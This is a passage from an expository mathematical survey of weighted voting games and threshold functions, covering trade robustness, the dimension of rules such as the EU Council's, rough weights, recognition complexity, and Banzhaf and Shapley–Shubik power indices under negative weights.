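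The proof does not require w to be non-negative or the rule to be monotone, so the same test works for any Boolean function. The exclusive-or function fails it, because {1} and {2} win while {1, 2} and the empty coalition lose. Elgot and Chow proved the theorem in threshold logic, where the property is called *asummability*. Gvozdeva and Slinko write that Taylor and Zwicker found their version for games later and independently.

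### How long the trade has to be

In most simple games that no weights can express, two winning coalitions can trade members so that both become losing. Other games require trades among more coalitions, and Winder showed that no fixed number of coalitions is enough for all numbers of voters.

Gvozdeva and Slinko construct a nine-voter game for which the shortest trade involves four coalitions. The voters have weights 1, 2, 5, 6, 10, 106, 105, 100 and 101. Coalitions above 112 win and those below 112 lose. Exactly eight coalitions have a total of 112, and the rule settles them individually:

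| Total of 112 | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| with voter 6 | {4, 6} | {1, 3, 6} |
| with voter 7 | {2, 3, 7} | {1, 4, 7} |
| with voter 8 | {1, 3, 4, 8} | {2, 5, 8} |
| with voter 9 | {1, 5, 9} | {3, 4, 9} |

The four winning coalitions together contain voters 1, 3 and 4 twice each and every other voter once, and so do the four losing ones. This is a trade, so no weights can express the game. No shorter trade exists. In any trade, the winning and losing coalitions have the same overall total. Each winning coalition totals at least 112 and each losing one at most 112, so every coalition in the trade must total exactly 112. Each of the voters 6 to 9 occurs in only one row, so the trade must use the winning and losing coalitions of a row equally often. The voters gained and lost in any three rows cannot cancel out, so the trade needs all four.

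For n voters, Taylor and Zwicker showed that it is enough to check trades of up to 2^(2ⁿ) coalitions. Gvozdeva and Slinko reduced this to

(n + 1) · n^(n/2),

which is 80 instead of 65,536 for four voters. Their proof resembles the one for the size of whole-number weights. At most n + 1 of the vectors are needed, Cramer's rule gives their multiplicities as determinants with entries −1, 0 and 1, and Hadamard's inequality bounds each determinant by n^(n/2). In the other direction, they show that some games need trades of at least (n − 1)/2 coalitions, rounded down, where the earlier bound was √n. The two bounds are still far apart.

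### Several sets of weights

An amendment passes under the Canadian rule when it passes in both of the weighted games [7; 1, 1, …, 1] and [1; 1, 1, 0, …, 0], with Ontario and Quebec listed first. Similarly, the family rule combines [1; 1, 1, 0, 0] for the parents with [1; 0, 0, 1, 1] for the children. Taylor and Zwicker defined a simple game's *dimension* as the fewest weighted games one can combine like this, so that winning all of them is equivalent to winning the original game. Weighted games have dimension 1, and both of these rules have dimension 2.

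Every simple game has a dimension. For each maximal losing coalition L, take the weighted game in which a coalition wins if it has at least one member outside L. A coalition wins all of these games exactly when no maximal losing coalition contains it, that is, when it wins the original game. The dimension is therefore at most the number of maximal losing coalitions.

O'Dwyer and Slinko (2016), in *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games*, obtain lower bounds on dimension from a criterion of Kurz and Napel. Each losing coalition must lose in at least one of the combined weighted games. Two losing coalitions that a trade can turn into two winning ones cannot both lose in the same weighted game, because the winning coalitions must win in every combined game. So if every two of k losing coalitions allow such a trade, the dimension is at least k.

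Suppose there are m couples and a proposal passes when at least one member of every couple supports it. The maximal losing coalitions are the m coalitions that contain everyone except one couple. Any two of them each contain the couple that the other lacks, and swapping one member of each of these couples makes both coalitions win. By the two bounds, the dimension is exactly m.

Now suppose a proposal passes when both members of some couple vote for it. The maximal losing coalitions contain one member of each couple, so m couples give 2ᵐ of them. Label the members of each couple a and b, and keep only the 2^(m−1) coalitions with an even number of a's. Any two of these differ in at least two couples. If one coalition trades its member of one such couple for the other coalition's member of a second, each coalition then has a complete couple and wins. So the dimension is at least 2^(m−1), which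 is 512 for ten couples. Taylor and Zwicker's examples also reach 2^(n/2−1) for n voters, as Olsen, Kurz and Molinero (2016) report in *On the Construction of High Dimensional Simple Games*.

The two couples rules are *duals*, which means that a coalition wins under one exactly when its complement loses under the other. O'Dwyer and Slinko regard the large difference that can exist between the dimensions of a rule and its dual as a weakness of dimension. Another weakness is that a representation with the fewest games may have to give equal voters unequal weights. In their example, two senior and five junior members pass a proposal with both seniors or with any five members. The rule requires a coalition to win just two games, [5; 4, 1.1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [5; 1.1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], which give the seniors different weights. No set of games that gives members of the same rank equal weights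 can represent the rule. In each such game, a senior would have at least half the quota and a junior at least a fifth, so one senior and three juniors would always win, but they lose under the rule.

### The Council of the European Union

Legal texts often state several conditions although one set of weights is enough. In the UN Security Council, the requirements of nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members reduce to a single weighted vote with a quota of 39. No single set of weights is enough for the Council of the European Union. Under the Treaty of Lisbon, a proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states, with at least 65% of the population, support it. It also passes if all but three states support it, whatever their population. With 28 members, at least 16 states must agree, and they must either have at least 65% of the population or number at least 25.

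This "or" raises the dimension. According to Olsen and colleagues, the dimension was known to be between 7 and 13,368. Chen, Cheung and Ng later wrote the second condition as a combination of 23 weighted games, and adding the 16-state condition gives an upper bound of 24. Kober and Weltge (2020) raised the lower bound to 8 in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules*. In November 2026, *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* showed that eight games are enough for the 2014 population figures, so the dimension for those figures is exactly 8. The paper calls this the largest known dimension of a rule in use at a major political institution. The Legislative Council of Hong Kong has dimension 3, as did the EU Council under the earlier Treaty of Nice. Computing the dimension of a combination of weighted games is NP-hard in general.

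If weighted games can be combined with "or" as well as "and", three are enough for the EU rule. The smallest number that suffices is called the *Boolean dimension*, and it is the same for a rule and its dual. In *A General Model for Multi-Parameter Weighted Voting Games*, Bhattacherjee, Chakravarty and Sarkar (2025) let any function of several weighted totals decide the outcome. The EU rule then needs only two sets of weights, one for counting states and one for counting people.

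They also propose "hyperplane voting games", in which a coalition wins if a weighted sum of its totals reaches a quota. For example, a company might consider both the share of stock and the share of shareholders behind a proposal. The idea is less new than they suggest, because a weighted sum of a coalition's totals equals the sum of its members' combined weights. In the company example, each shareholder's combined weight is a fixed multiple of their stock plus a constant. The result is an ordinary weighted voting game if the coefficients are non-negative, and a linear threshold function if some are negative.

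### Negative weights do not lower the dimension

No single threshold function equals the family rule, with or without negative weights. Negative weights also don't allow a rule of dimension 8 to be written with fewer than eight threshold functions.

*Proposition.* If a simple game is the combination of d threshold functions that must all say yes, then its dimension is at most d.

To prove this, let f₁, …, f_d be the threshold functions, and let Nⱼ be the set of voters with negative weight in fⱼ. Define a rule gⱼ in which a coalition S wins exactly when S ∪ Nⱼ wins in fⱼ. This replaces the negative weights with zero and raises the quota by the sum of their absolute values.

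Suppose S wins in every gⱼ. Then S together with Nⱼ reaches the threshold of fⱼ. Adding Nⱼ to S cannot raise its total, because the weights in Nⱼ are negative, so S also reaches the threshold. S therefore wins in every fⱼ, and so in the game. Conversely, suppose S wins in the game. By monotonicity, S together with Nⱼ also wins in the game and therefore in fⱼ, so S wins in gⱼ. The rules g₁, …, g_d therefore combine to the same game, and their weights are non-negative. If some gⱼ passes everything, we can leave it out.

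Removing a negative weight from an inequality requires raising its quota. For instance, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 together require both voters 1 and 2 to agree. Counting voter 3 as always present turns the first inequality into x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which preserves the combined rule. Dropping voter 3's weight without raising the quota would give x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the combined rule would become majority rule.

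When the combined rule requires only one of the d functions to equal 1, setting the negative weights to zero and keeping the quota leaves the rule unchanged. This counts the negative-weight voters as always absent, and by monotonicity a coalition that wins without some of its members also wins with them. The replacements for "and" and "or" treat the quota differently, so this argument doesn't settle whether negative weights could shorten formulas that mix the two.

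### Rough weights

Many games without weights have *rough weights*, where coalitions that exactly meet the quota may win or lose. The family has rough weights [2; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Coalitions of three or four win, single people lose, and the six pairs exactly meet the quota. The Canadian rule has rough weights [8; 2, 2, 1, …, 1], where Ontario and Quebec each have weight 2. All four coalitions in the earlier table total exactly 8.

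Under rough weights, every winning coalition has at least the quota and every losing coalition has at most the quota. A trade from winning to losing coalitions keeps the total weight the same, so every coalition in it must weigh exactly the quota, as in the nine-voter game. If the trade has the coalition of all voters on the winning side and the empty coalition on the losing side, the quota must equal both the total weight and zero. Every weight would then be zero, which the definition forbids, so a game with such a trade has no rough weights. Gvozdeva and Slinko prove the converse, that every game without rough weights has such a trade.

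Their main example is a seven-voter game that von Neumann and Morgenstern already knew. With the voters numbered 1 to 7 around a circle, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 4} and its six rotations, such as {2, 3, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. These are the lines of the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points in which any two lines meet in exactly one point. The complement of a line contains no line, so it loses. Each voter belongs to three of the seven lines and therefore to four of the seven complements. The seven lines and the coalition of all voters contain each voter four times, and so do the seven complements and the empty coalition. This trade of eight coalitions rules out rough weights, and no shorter trade of this kind exists. For seven voters, Gvozdeva and Slinko's general bound on the length of such a trade is about 7,260. *Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games* (2021) lowers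 it to twice the largest determinant of an 8 × 8 matrix of zeros and ones, which is 112.

A function that isn't monotone may need a negative rough weight, as in the earlier example from *On α-roughly weighted games* with weights 1, 1 and −2. A simple game never needs one, because setting its negative weights to zero leaves the rough weights valid.

For games without rough weights, we can still measure how badly weights fail. Scale the weights so that every winning coalition has a total of at least 1, and let α be the smallest possible value for the largest total of a losing coalition. Hof, Kern and colleagues (2018) note in *Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games* that the weighted games are exactly those with α < 1. Suppose that an even number n of voters sit around a table and any two neighbours can pass a proposal. Each pair of neighbours has a total of at least 1, so all the voters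 together have at least n/2. The voters in odd-numbered seats form a losing coalition, as do those in even-numbered seats, and at least one of these groups has a total of n/4 or more. Giving everyone weight 1/2 makes the largest losing total exactly n/4, so α = n/4. For n = 4, this is the family rule, with parents and children in alternate seats, and α = 1.

Freixas and Kurz conjectured that α is at most n/4 for every simple game. Hof and colleagues proved a weaker bound of 2n/7.

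Dimension and α can each grow while the other stays bounded. With n/2 parents and n/2 children, the family rule still has dimension 2, but α = n/4. O'Dwyer and Slinko take d senior and 2d junior voters and let a proposal pass with two seniors or any four voters. This game has dimension at least d, but rough weights of 2 for seniors and 1 for juniors, with quota 4, work for every d.

### Recognizing a weighted voting game

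The difficulty of deciding whether a rule is a weighted voting game depends on how the rule is described. If the description lists the minimal winning coalitions, an algorithm due to Peled and Simeone decides this in time polynomial in the length of the list. It first checks whether every two voters can be ranked. If not, the game has no weights. If so, the algorithm computes the maximal losing coalitions and uses linear programming to look for non-negative weights and a quota q such that each minimal winning coalition has total weight at least q and each maximal losing coalition has total weight at most q − 1.

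The ranking check is needed because the list of maximal losing coalitions can be exponentially longer than the list of minimal winning ones. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (Freixas, Molinero and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a rule that passes a proposal when both members of at least one couple vote for it. With m couples, this rule has m minimal winning coalitions and 2ᵐ maximal losing ones. When the voters can be ranked, the list of maximal losing coalitions is only polynomially longer. The paper also shows that testing whether weights can express a rule takes polynomial time when the description lists all winning coalitions, all losing coalitions or the maximal losing ones.

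Linear programming is slow on long lists of minimal winning coalitions. *Implementations of two Algorithms for the Threshold Synthesis Problem* (Smaus, Schilling and Wenzelmann, 2023) gives a running time of order m⁷t⁵ for m variables and t coalitions. Smaus had proposed a method that only counts how often variables occur in the list, but the three implemented it and found that it sometimes misses weights that exist. *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* (2016) describes whether a polynomial-time method exists without linear programming as an open problem.

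When a rule is given as a weighted formula with non-negative weights, recognition only requires checking that the quota is positive and at most the total weight. Allowing even one negative weight makes the problem coNP-complete.

The problem belongs to coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof, which shows that the empty coalition wins, that the coalition of all voters loses, or that some winning coalition loses when the voter with negative weight joins. The hardness proof starts with an ordinary weighted voting game and flips one of its voters, i. By the flipping lemma, this changes i's weight from w to −w and the quota from q to q − w.

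If i is null, flipping i changes nothing, so the new formula still describes a weighted voting game. If i is not null, some coalition S loses without i and wins with i. After the flip, S wins without i and loses with i, so the new rule is not monotone. The flipped formula describes a weighted voting game exactly when i is null, so a fast method for recognizing weighted voting games would also detect null voters quickly.

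Detecting null voters is hard because the partition problem reduces to it, as in the earlier argument about mixed-sign formulas. If positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ sum to 2T, the last voter in [T + 1; a₁, …, aₙ, 1] matters exactly when the numbers split into two groups with equal sums.

Checking whether a rule is monotone is hard only when the weights have many digits. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, the only negative weight is −u and the threshold is t. The rule is monotone exactly when no coalition of the other voters has a total from t to t + u − 1. A computer can build a table of all possible totals by adding one voter at a time, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of voters times the total weight. Bhattacherjee and colleagues use similar tables to count the coalitions in which a voter is pivotal. For a council whose weights are in the hundreds, the check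 is immediate.

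## Voting power under negative weights

The earlier game [51; 50, 49, 1] shows that weights are a poor guide to influence. Political scientists instead measure how often a voter's support changes the outcome. Their two standard measures, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, also apply to rules with negative weights. Flipping a voter changes the sign of that voter's Banzhaf index and doesn't affect anyone else's, but it can change every other voter's Shapley–Shubik index.

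### The indices

Let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. When voter i joins S, the outcome changes by

dᵢ(S) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Voter i is pivotal for S if dᵢ(S) is not zero. In a simple game, dᵢ(S) is 0 or 1, because adding a supporter never turns a win into a loss. Under a non-monotone rule, it can also be −1.

The *Banzhaf index* is the plain average of dᵢ(S) over the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that do not contain i:

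βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ dᵢ(S).

In a simple game, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voter i's power is the probability that i is pivotal when each of the other voters decides by tossing a fair coin. According to *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, but it became popular only after John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* φᵢ is the average of dᵢ(S) over all n! orders in which the voters can join, where S consists of the voters who join before i. If S has s members, it comes immediately before i in s!(n − s − 1)! of the orders, so

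φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · dᵢ(S).

The idea is that the most enthusiastic voters join first, and the one whose support passes the proposal can bargain for concessions. This formula gives more weight than the Banzhaf index to very small and very large coalitions. With five voters, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/5 and a coalition of two has weight 1/30.

A *semivalue* is any weighted average Σ pₛ · dᵢ(S) over the coalitions S without i, where the weight pₛ depends only on the size of S. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1 over these coalitions.

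In [3; 2, 1, 1], voter A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, and B is pivotal only when A votes yes and C votes no. The Banzhaf indices are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In a random order, A is pivotal unless A joins first, so the Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The *Chow parameters* come from threshold logic. Code the votes s₁, …, sₙ and the outcome F as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let E denote the average over all 2ⁿ vote patterns. The parameters are the n + 1 numbers

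c₀ = E[F] and cᵢ = E[F · sᵢ] for each voter i.

### Chow parameters are signed Banzhaf indices

*Proposition.* For every Boolean function, cᵢ = βᵢ.

To prove this, we split the vote patterns into two halves, one where i votes yes and one where i votes no. Then cᵢ is half the difference between the average of F on the first half and its average on the second. Since F = 2v − 1, a difference in F is twice the corresponding difference in v. So cᵢ is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is βᵢ.

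So in a voting game, a voter's Chow parameter is the probability that the voter is pivotal. In a threshold function where voter i has a negative weight, i's joining a coalition can only turn a win into a loss, so every non-zero dᵢ(S) is −1 and cᵢ is minus the probability that i is pivotal.

In the three-voter example x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, adding voter 3 turns the winning coalitions {1} and {2} into losing ones and makes no difference to {1, 2} or the empty coalition, so β₃ = −1/2. Adding voter 1 turns the empty coalition and {2, 3} into winning ones and makes no difference to {2} or {3}, so β₁ = 1/2, and β₂ = 1/2 by symmetry. Replacing x₃ with 1 − x₃ gives majority rule, where all three indices are 1/2.

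*Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* notes that, for every unate function, the size of cᵢ equals the probability that voter i is pivotal. For other functions, positive and negative changes can cancel. Under exclusive or, each of the two voters is always pivotal, but half the changes are +1 and half are −1, so both Chow parameters are zero.

*On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* describes the Chow parameters as exactly the Banzhaf indices before normalization. This holds for weights of any sign under the formula for βᵢ above, but only up to sign if the Banzhaf index is defined as a probability.

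### Chow's theorem

*Theorem (Chow, 1961).* If F is a threshold function, with weights of any sign, and G is a Boolean function with the same n + 1 Chow parameters, then G = F.

O'Donnell and Servedio give a short proof. Write F as the sign of L = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, and shift w₀ slightly, if necessary, so that L is never zero. Since F and G have the same Chow parameters,

0 = Σ wⱼ(cⱼ(F) − cⱼ(G)) = E[L · (F − G)],

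where j runs from 0 to n. Vote patterns on which F and G agree contribute nothing to the average. Where they disagree, F − G is 2 or −2 and has the same sign as F, which is the sign of L, so the product is 2|L| and positive. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so F and G never disagree.

Trade robustness gives another proof that the Chow parameters determine a threshold function. These parameters are equivalent to the number of winning coalitions and the number of winning coalitions that contain each voter. Suppose F is a threshold function and a different function G has the same parameters. Then the coalitions that win only under F and those that win only under G are equally numerous and contain each voter equally often. Exchanging members would therefore turn winning coalitions of F into losing ones, which is impossible because threshold functions are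 trade robust.

Equal Chow parameters guarantee that two functions are the same only if one of them is a threshold function. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (2012) gives the example of parity, which outputs yes when an odd number of voters say yes. With two or more voters, parity and its negation both have all Chow parameters equal to zero. Different monotone rules can also share their parameters. Lapidot (1972), in *The Counting Vector of a Simple Game*, has an example with seven voters where every coalition of four or more wins, as do seven coalitions of three. In one version, the seven are the lines of the Fano plane. Exchanging voters 4 and 5 between two of the lines gives a different game, in which some of the winning coalitions of three are disjoint, but every voter belongs to as many winning coalitions as before.

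O'Donnell and Servedio credit Tannenbaum with proving Chow's theorem at the same time as Chow. Lapidot's version, from a 1968 master's thesis, doesn't use the total number of winning coalitions. It shows that two weighted voting games are the same if, for every voter, they have the same number of winning coalitions containing that voter.

The proof counts the coalitions on which two such games disagree. Suppose a coalitions win only in game 1 and b coalitions win only in game 2. These two lists of coalitions contain each voter equally often, so they have the same total weight. Under game 1's weights and quota q, the first list weighs at least aq, and the second weighs less than bq unless it is empty. So a < b unless both are zero. The same argument with game 2's weights gives b < a unless both are zero. Both must therefore be zero, so the games are the same.

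The first half of the argument doesn't use game 2's weights, so a weighted game has the fewest winning coalitions among all simple games with the same n numbers. The proof also works for negative weights as long as both thresholds are positive. Otherwise, the total number of winning coalitions is also needed to identify the rule. For example, only {1} wins under x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, while {1} and the empty coalition win under −x₂ ≥ 0. Under both rules, voter 1 belongs to one winning coalition and voter 2 to none, although the totals differ.

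Lapidot used the theorem to answer Isbell's question about how many weighted voting games there can be. Each of the n numbers lies between 1 and 2ⁿ⁻¹, so there are at most 2^(n(n−1)) games. For two voters, this bound is four, which is the exact number.

### The Shapley–Shubik index, order by order

The table lists the six orders in which voters can join under x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1. The last column gives the pivotal voter under majority rule, who is always the second to join.

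| Order | Outcome after each voter joins | Changes | Pivotal under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | wins, wins, wins | voter 1: +1 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | wins, loses, wins | voter 1: +1, voter 3: −1, voter 2: +1 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | wins, wins, wins | voter 2: +1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | wins, loses, wins | voter 2: +1, voter 3: −1, voter 1: +1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | loses, loses, wins | voter 2: +1 | 1 |
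| 3, 2, 1 | loses, loses, wins | voter 1: +1 | 2 |

Across the six orders in which the three voters can join a coalition, voters 1 and 2 each turn it from losing to winning in four, and voter 3 turns it from winning to losing in two. Their indices are therefore 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, while under majority rule each voter has an index of 1/3.

Flipping voter C in [3; 2, 1, 1] has a similar effect. A proposal then passes when A votes yes and either B votes yes or C votes no. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) uses this function as a worked example and gives A an index of 5/6.

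| Rule | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| [2; 1, 1, 1] | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | 2/3, 2/3, −1/3 |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 2 | 3/4, 1/4, −1/4 | 5/6, 1/3, −1/6 |

In both pairs, the flipped voter's Shapley–Shubik index changes only in sign, while the indices of the other two voters change in size.

### Owen's formula

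If each voter i votes yes independently with probability pᵢ, the probability that the proposal passes is a function of p₁, …, pₙ that is linear in each pᵢ. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced this function for games in general. Its slope with respect to pᵢ is the probability of passing when i votes yes minus the probability of passing when i votes no. Dᵢ(p) denotes this slope when all the other voters have the same yes-probability p.

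*Owen's formula.* φᵢ is the integral of Dᵢ(p) from p = 0 to p = 1.

When all voters have the same p, a coalition S of s other voters forms with probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so Dᵢ(p) is the sum of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · dᵢ(S) over all S. Integrating Dᵢ(p) from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik index, because the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight of S in that index. The Banzhaf index is Dᵢ(1/2), as Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*.

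Flipping voter j replaces pⱼ by 1 − pⱼ and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. At p = 1/2, pⱼ stays the same too, so the Banzhaf indices keep their sizes. At any other p, voter j votes yes with probability 1 − p while the others do so with probability p, whereas Owen's formula uses the same probability for every voter.

Under majority rule, voter 1 is pivotal when voters 2 and 3 disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p) and averages 1/3 over all p. Under x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, voter 1 is pivotal when voters 2 and 3 agree, which has probability p² + (1 − p)² and averages 2/3. At p = 1/2, both probabilities are 1/2. Voter 3 is pivotal under both rules when voters 1 and 2 disagree, so the size of voter 3's index stays at 1/3. In general, flipping one voter's vote in a rule preserves the size of that voter's own index, because whether a voter is pivotal depends only on the other voters' votes.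 Flipping every voter's vote also preserves the size of every index, because averaging over 1 − p is the same as averaging over p.

Napel describes a model of Straffin's in which each voter j's yes-probability pⱼ is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter's average probability of being pivotal is then the Banzhaf index. Because 1 − pⱼ has the same distribution as pⱼ, flipping voters does not change this index. The Shapley–Shubik index is sensitive to flips because its model assumes that all voters share the same yes-probability.

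Which index to use for a flipped voter therefore depends on whether the voters' opinions or their ballots lean the same way. If voter 3 has an ordinary role but a ballot worded "Do you oppose the proposal?", the opinions lean the same way, and the indices of majority rule apply. If the ballots lean the same way and the rule really counts voter 3's yes against the proposal, the right indices are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3.

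The difference can be much larger than in the three-voter example. Take the earlier "Almost Negation" rule, where one contrary voter's weight of −(n − 2) nearly cancels the combined weight of the other n − 1 voters. An ordinary voter is pivotal only when all the other voters, including the contrary one, vote alike. This has probability pⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny at p = 1/2 but close to 1 when p is near 0 or 1, and its average is 2/n. For ten voters:

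| | Contrary voter | Each ordinary voter |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | −0.996 | 0.004 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Banzhaf index after flipping the contrary voter | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Shapley–Shubik index after flipping the contrary voter | 0.8 | 0.022 |

With four voters, the contrary voter's Banzhaf index is −3/4 and each ordinary voter's is 1/4, but all four Shapley–Shubik indices have absolute value 1/2. So when weights have mixed signs, comparing the absolute values of two voters' Banzhaf indices shows whose weight is larger in absolute value, but comparing their Shapley–Shubik indices this way no longer does. O'Donnell and Servedio note that if one voter is pivotal more often than another when votes are random, that voter's weight is larger in absolute value.

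In some rules, one can calculate how a sign flip changes a semivalue without knowing the voters' weights. The main proof of *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* uses such a rule, in which two voters each have minus half the total weight of the other n. Making both negative weights positive lowers every other voter's index by pₙ₊₁ − pₙ₋₁, where pₖ is the semivalue's weight for coalitions of k members. This difference is zero for the Banzhaf index and (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) for the Shapley–Shubik index, or about 0.1 when n = 8.

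### Shapley–Shubik indices as correlations

De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem*, define the index for any Boolean function by the average over orders, and then express it through correlations, as Chow did for the Banzhaf index. Their vote patterns are not uniformly random. They leave out the two unanimous patterns and choose the number k of yes votes with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k). Let rᵢ be the average of F · sᵢ under this distribution, r̄ the mean of r₁, …, rₙ, and Λ the sum of 1/k + 1/(n − k) for k from 1 to n − 1. With outcomes coded as 0 and 1, their formula becomes

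φᵢ = (v(N) − v(∅))/n + (Λ/4)(rᵢ − r̄),

where N is the coalition of all voters.

For three voters, Λ = 3 and all six non-unanimous patterns are equally likely. Under x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, the outcome on these patterns is always the opposite of voter 3's vote, so r₃ = −1, while r₁ = r₂ = 1/3. The mean correlation is −1/9. The formula therefore gives 1/3 + (3/4)(4/9) = 2/3 for voters 1 and 2 and 1/3 − (3/4)(8/9) = −1/3 for voter 3. A voter's index depends on the difference between that voter's correlation and the mean, so voter 3's negative correlation raises the other two indices by lowering the mean.

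The Shapley–Shubik indices do not identify a rule by themselves. With three equal voters, they are 1/3 each whether the quota is one, two or three votes. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* proves a weaker analogue of Chow's theorem, in which two threshold functions with the same Shapley–Shubik indices are identical if they have representations with the same total weight and threshold. The proof adapts Chow's, and the condition on the total weight cancels a term that doesn't occur for the Banzhaf index.

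### Sums and shares

As voters join one at a time, the changes in the outcome add up to the final outcome minus the initial one, so the Shapley–Shubik indices of any Boolean function v add up to v(N) − v(∅). In a simple game, this sum is 1. As *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) points out, the outcome then changes exactly once in every order, so each voter's index is the probability that they cause the change in a random order. Under a rule that isn't monotone, the sum can also be 0 or −1. For example, the indices for x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 are 1/2 and −1/2, which add up to 0.

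*On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) derives the sum from Owen's formula and Russo's lemma. By Russo's lemma, the slopes Dᵢ(p) add up to the rate at which the probability of passing changes with p. For "Almost Negation" with ten voters, the Banzhaf indices add up to −0.96, so a proposal becomes less likely to pass as p rises above one half.

Power indices that sum to 1 cannot be read as shares of the power if any of them is negative. With indices of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, for example, voters 1 and 2 would together hold 4/3 of the power.

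The Banzhaf indices need not add up to 1 even in a voting game, so authors often *normalize* them by dividing each by their sum. Napel warns that the normalized indices lose their meaning as probabilities. With negative weights, the results can also be absurd. In the three-voter example, the normalized indices are 1, 1 and −1. For "Almost Negation" with four voters, the sum is zero, so the normalized indices don't exist. With five voters, the Banzhaf indices are 1/8 for each ordinary voter and −7/8 for the contrary one, so the sum is −3/8. Normalizing gives −1/3 for each ordinary voter and 7/3 for the contrary one, which reverses all the signs. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids these problems and gives the normalized indices of the flipped game with the original signs attached.

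One can also ignore the signs and define a voter's Shapley–Shubik index as the probability that the voter changes the outcome in either direction. Banakh and Michno define it this way, by integrating the voter's probability of being pivotal over p. The indices then sum to the average number of outcome changes per ordering of the voters, which is 5/3 in the three-voter example. This sum is at most 1 for monotone functions, but Banakh and Michno describe a family of unate functions for which it grows like the square root of n.

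Such growth occurs in a simple game where half of n voters have weight 1, the other half have weight −1, and the quota is 1. As voters join in random order, the total moves up or down by 1 at each step and finishes at 0. The outcome changes whenever the total moves between 0 and 1. The average number of changes is 2ⁿ/C(n, n/2) − 1, which is about √(πn/2) for large n. For 100 voters, the average is 11.6.

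### Reading a negative index

For threshold functions, the absolute value of either index is still a probability, because each voter can change the outcome in only one direction. This is false for functions that aren't unate, as the exclusive-or example shows.

A negative Banzhaf index is also a difference between two probabilities. Under the rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, if voters 1 and 2 vote by tossing fair coins, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 when voter 3 votes no and 1/4 when voter 3 votes yes. Therefore β₃ = 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

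The index also determines the probability that a voter gets the outcome they vote for. Napel gives this probability as 1/2 + βᵢ/2 for voting games. The same formula holds for every Boolean function with cᵢ in place of βᵢ, because cᵢ is the probability that i's vote matches the outcome minus the probability that it doesn't. Voter 3 therefore gets the outcome they vote for 1/4 of the time, compared with 3/4 under majority rule.

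Both of these readings assume that the votes are independent. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, distinguish a voter's *influence*, the probability of being pivotal, from the voter's *effect*, the probability of passing given a yes vote minus the probability of passing given a no vote. When votes are dependent, the effect can be negative even in a voting game. Their examples are a voter who always backs the underdog in the polls and a committee member who antagonizes the others. Even a null voter can have a large effect by always voting for the expected winner. With independent votes, a negative effect can only come from the rule, but in real voting records it may come from the dependence between votes.

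## Recovering weights from target power indices

*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) describes the voting scheme of the European Economic Community in 1957. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Its Banzhaf index was therefore 0, while Belgium's was 3/16 and Germany's was 5/16.

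Designers who want a different distribution of power have to work backwards from the target indices to the weights. Voting theorists call this the *inverse power index problem*, and computer scientists call the Banzhaf version the *Chow parameters problem*.

### The same problem in two fields

Engineers were working on the problem by about 1960. They could calculate a gate's Chow parameters from its truth table and then look up the weights in a printed table. O'Donnell and Servedio mention such tables for functions of six, seven and eight inputs. Voting theorists wanted to choose weights for constitutions, such as European Union voting rules that would make each state's Banzhaf index proportional to the square root of its population. Felsenthal and Machover called the choice of weights a "fundamental constitutional problem".

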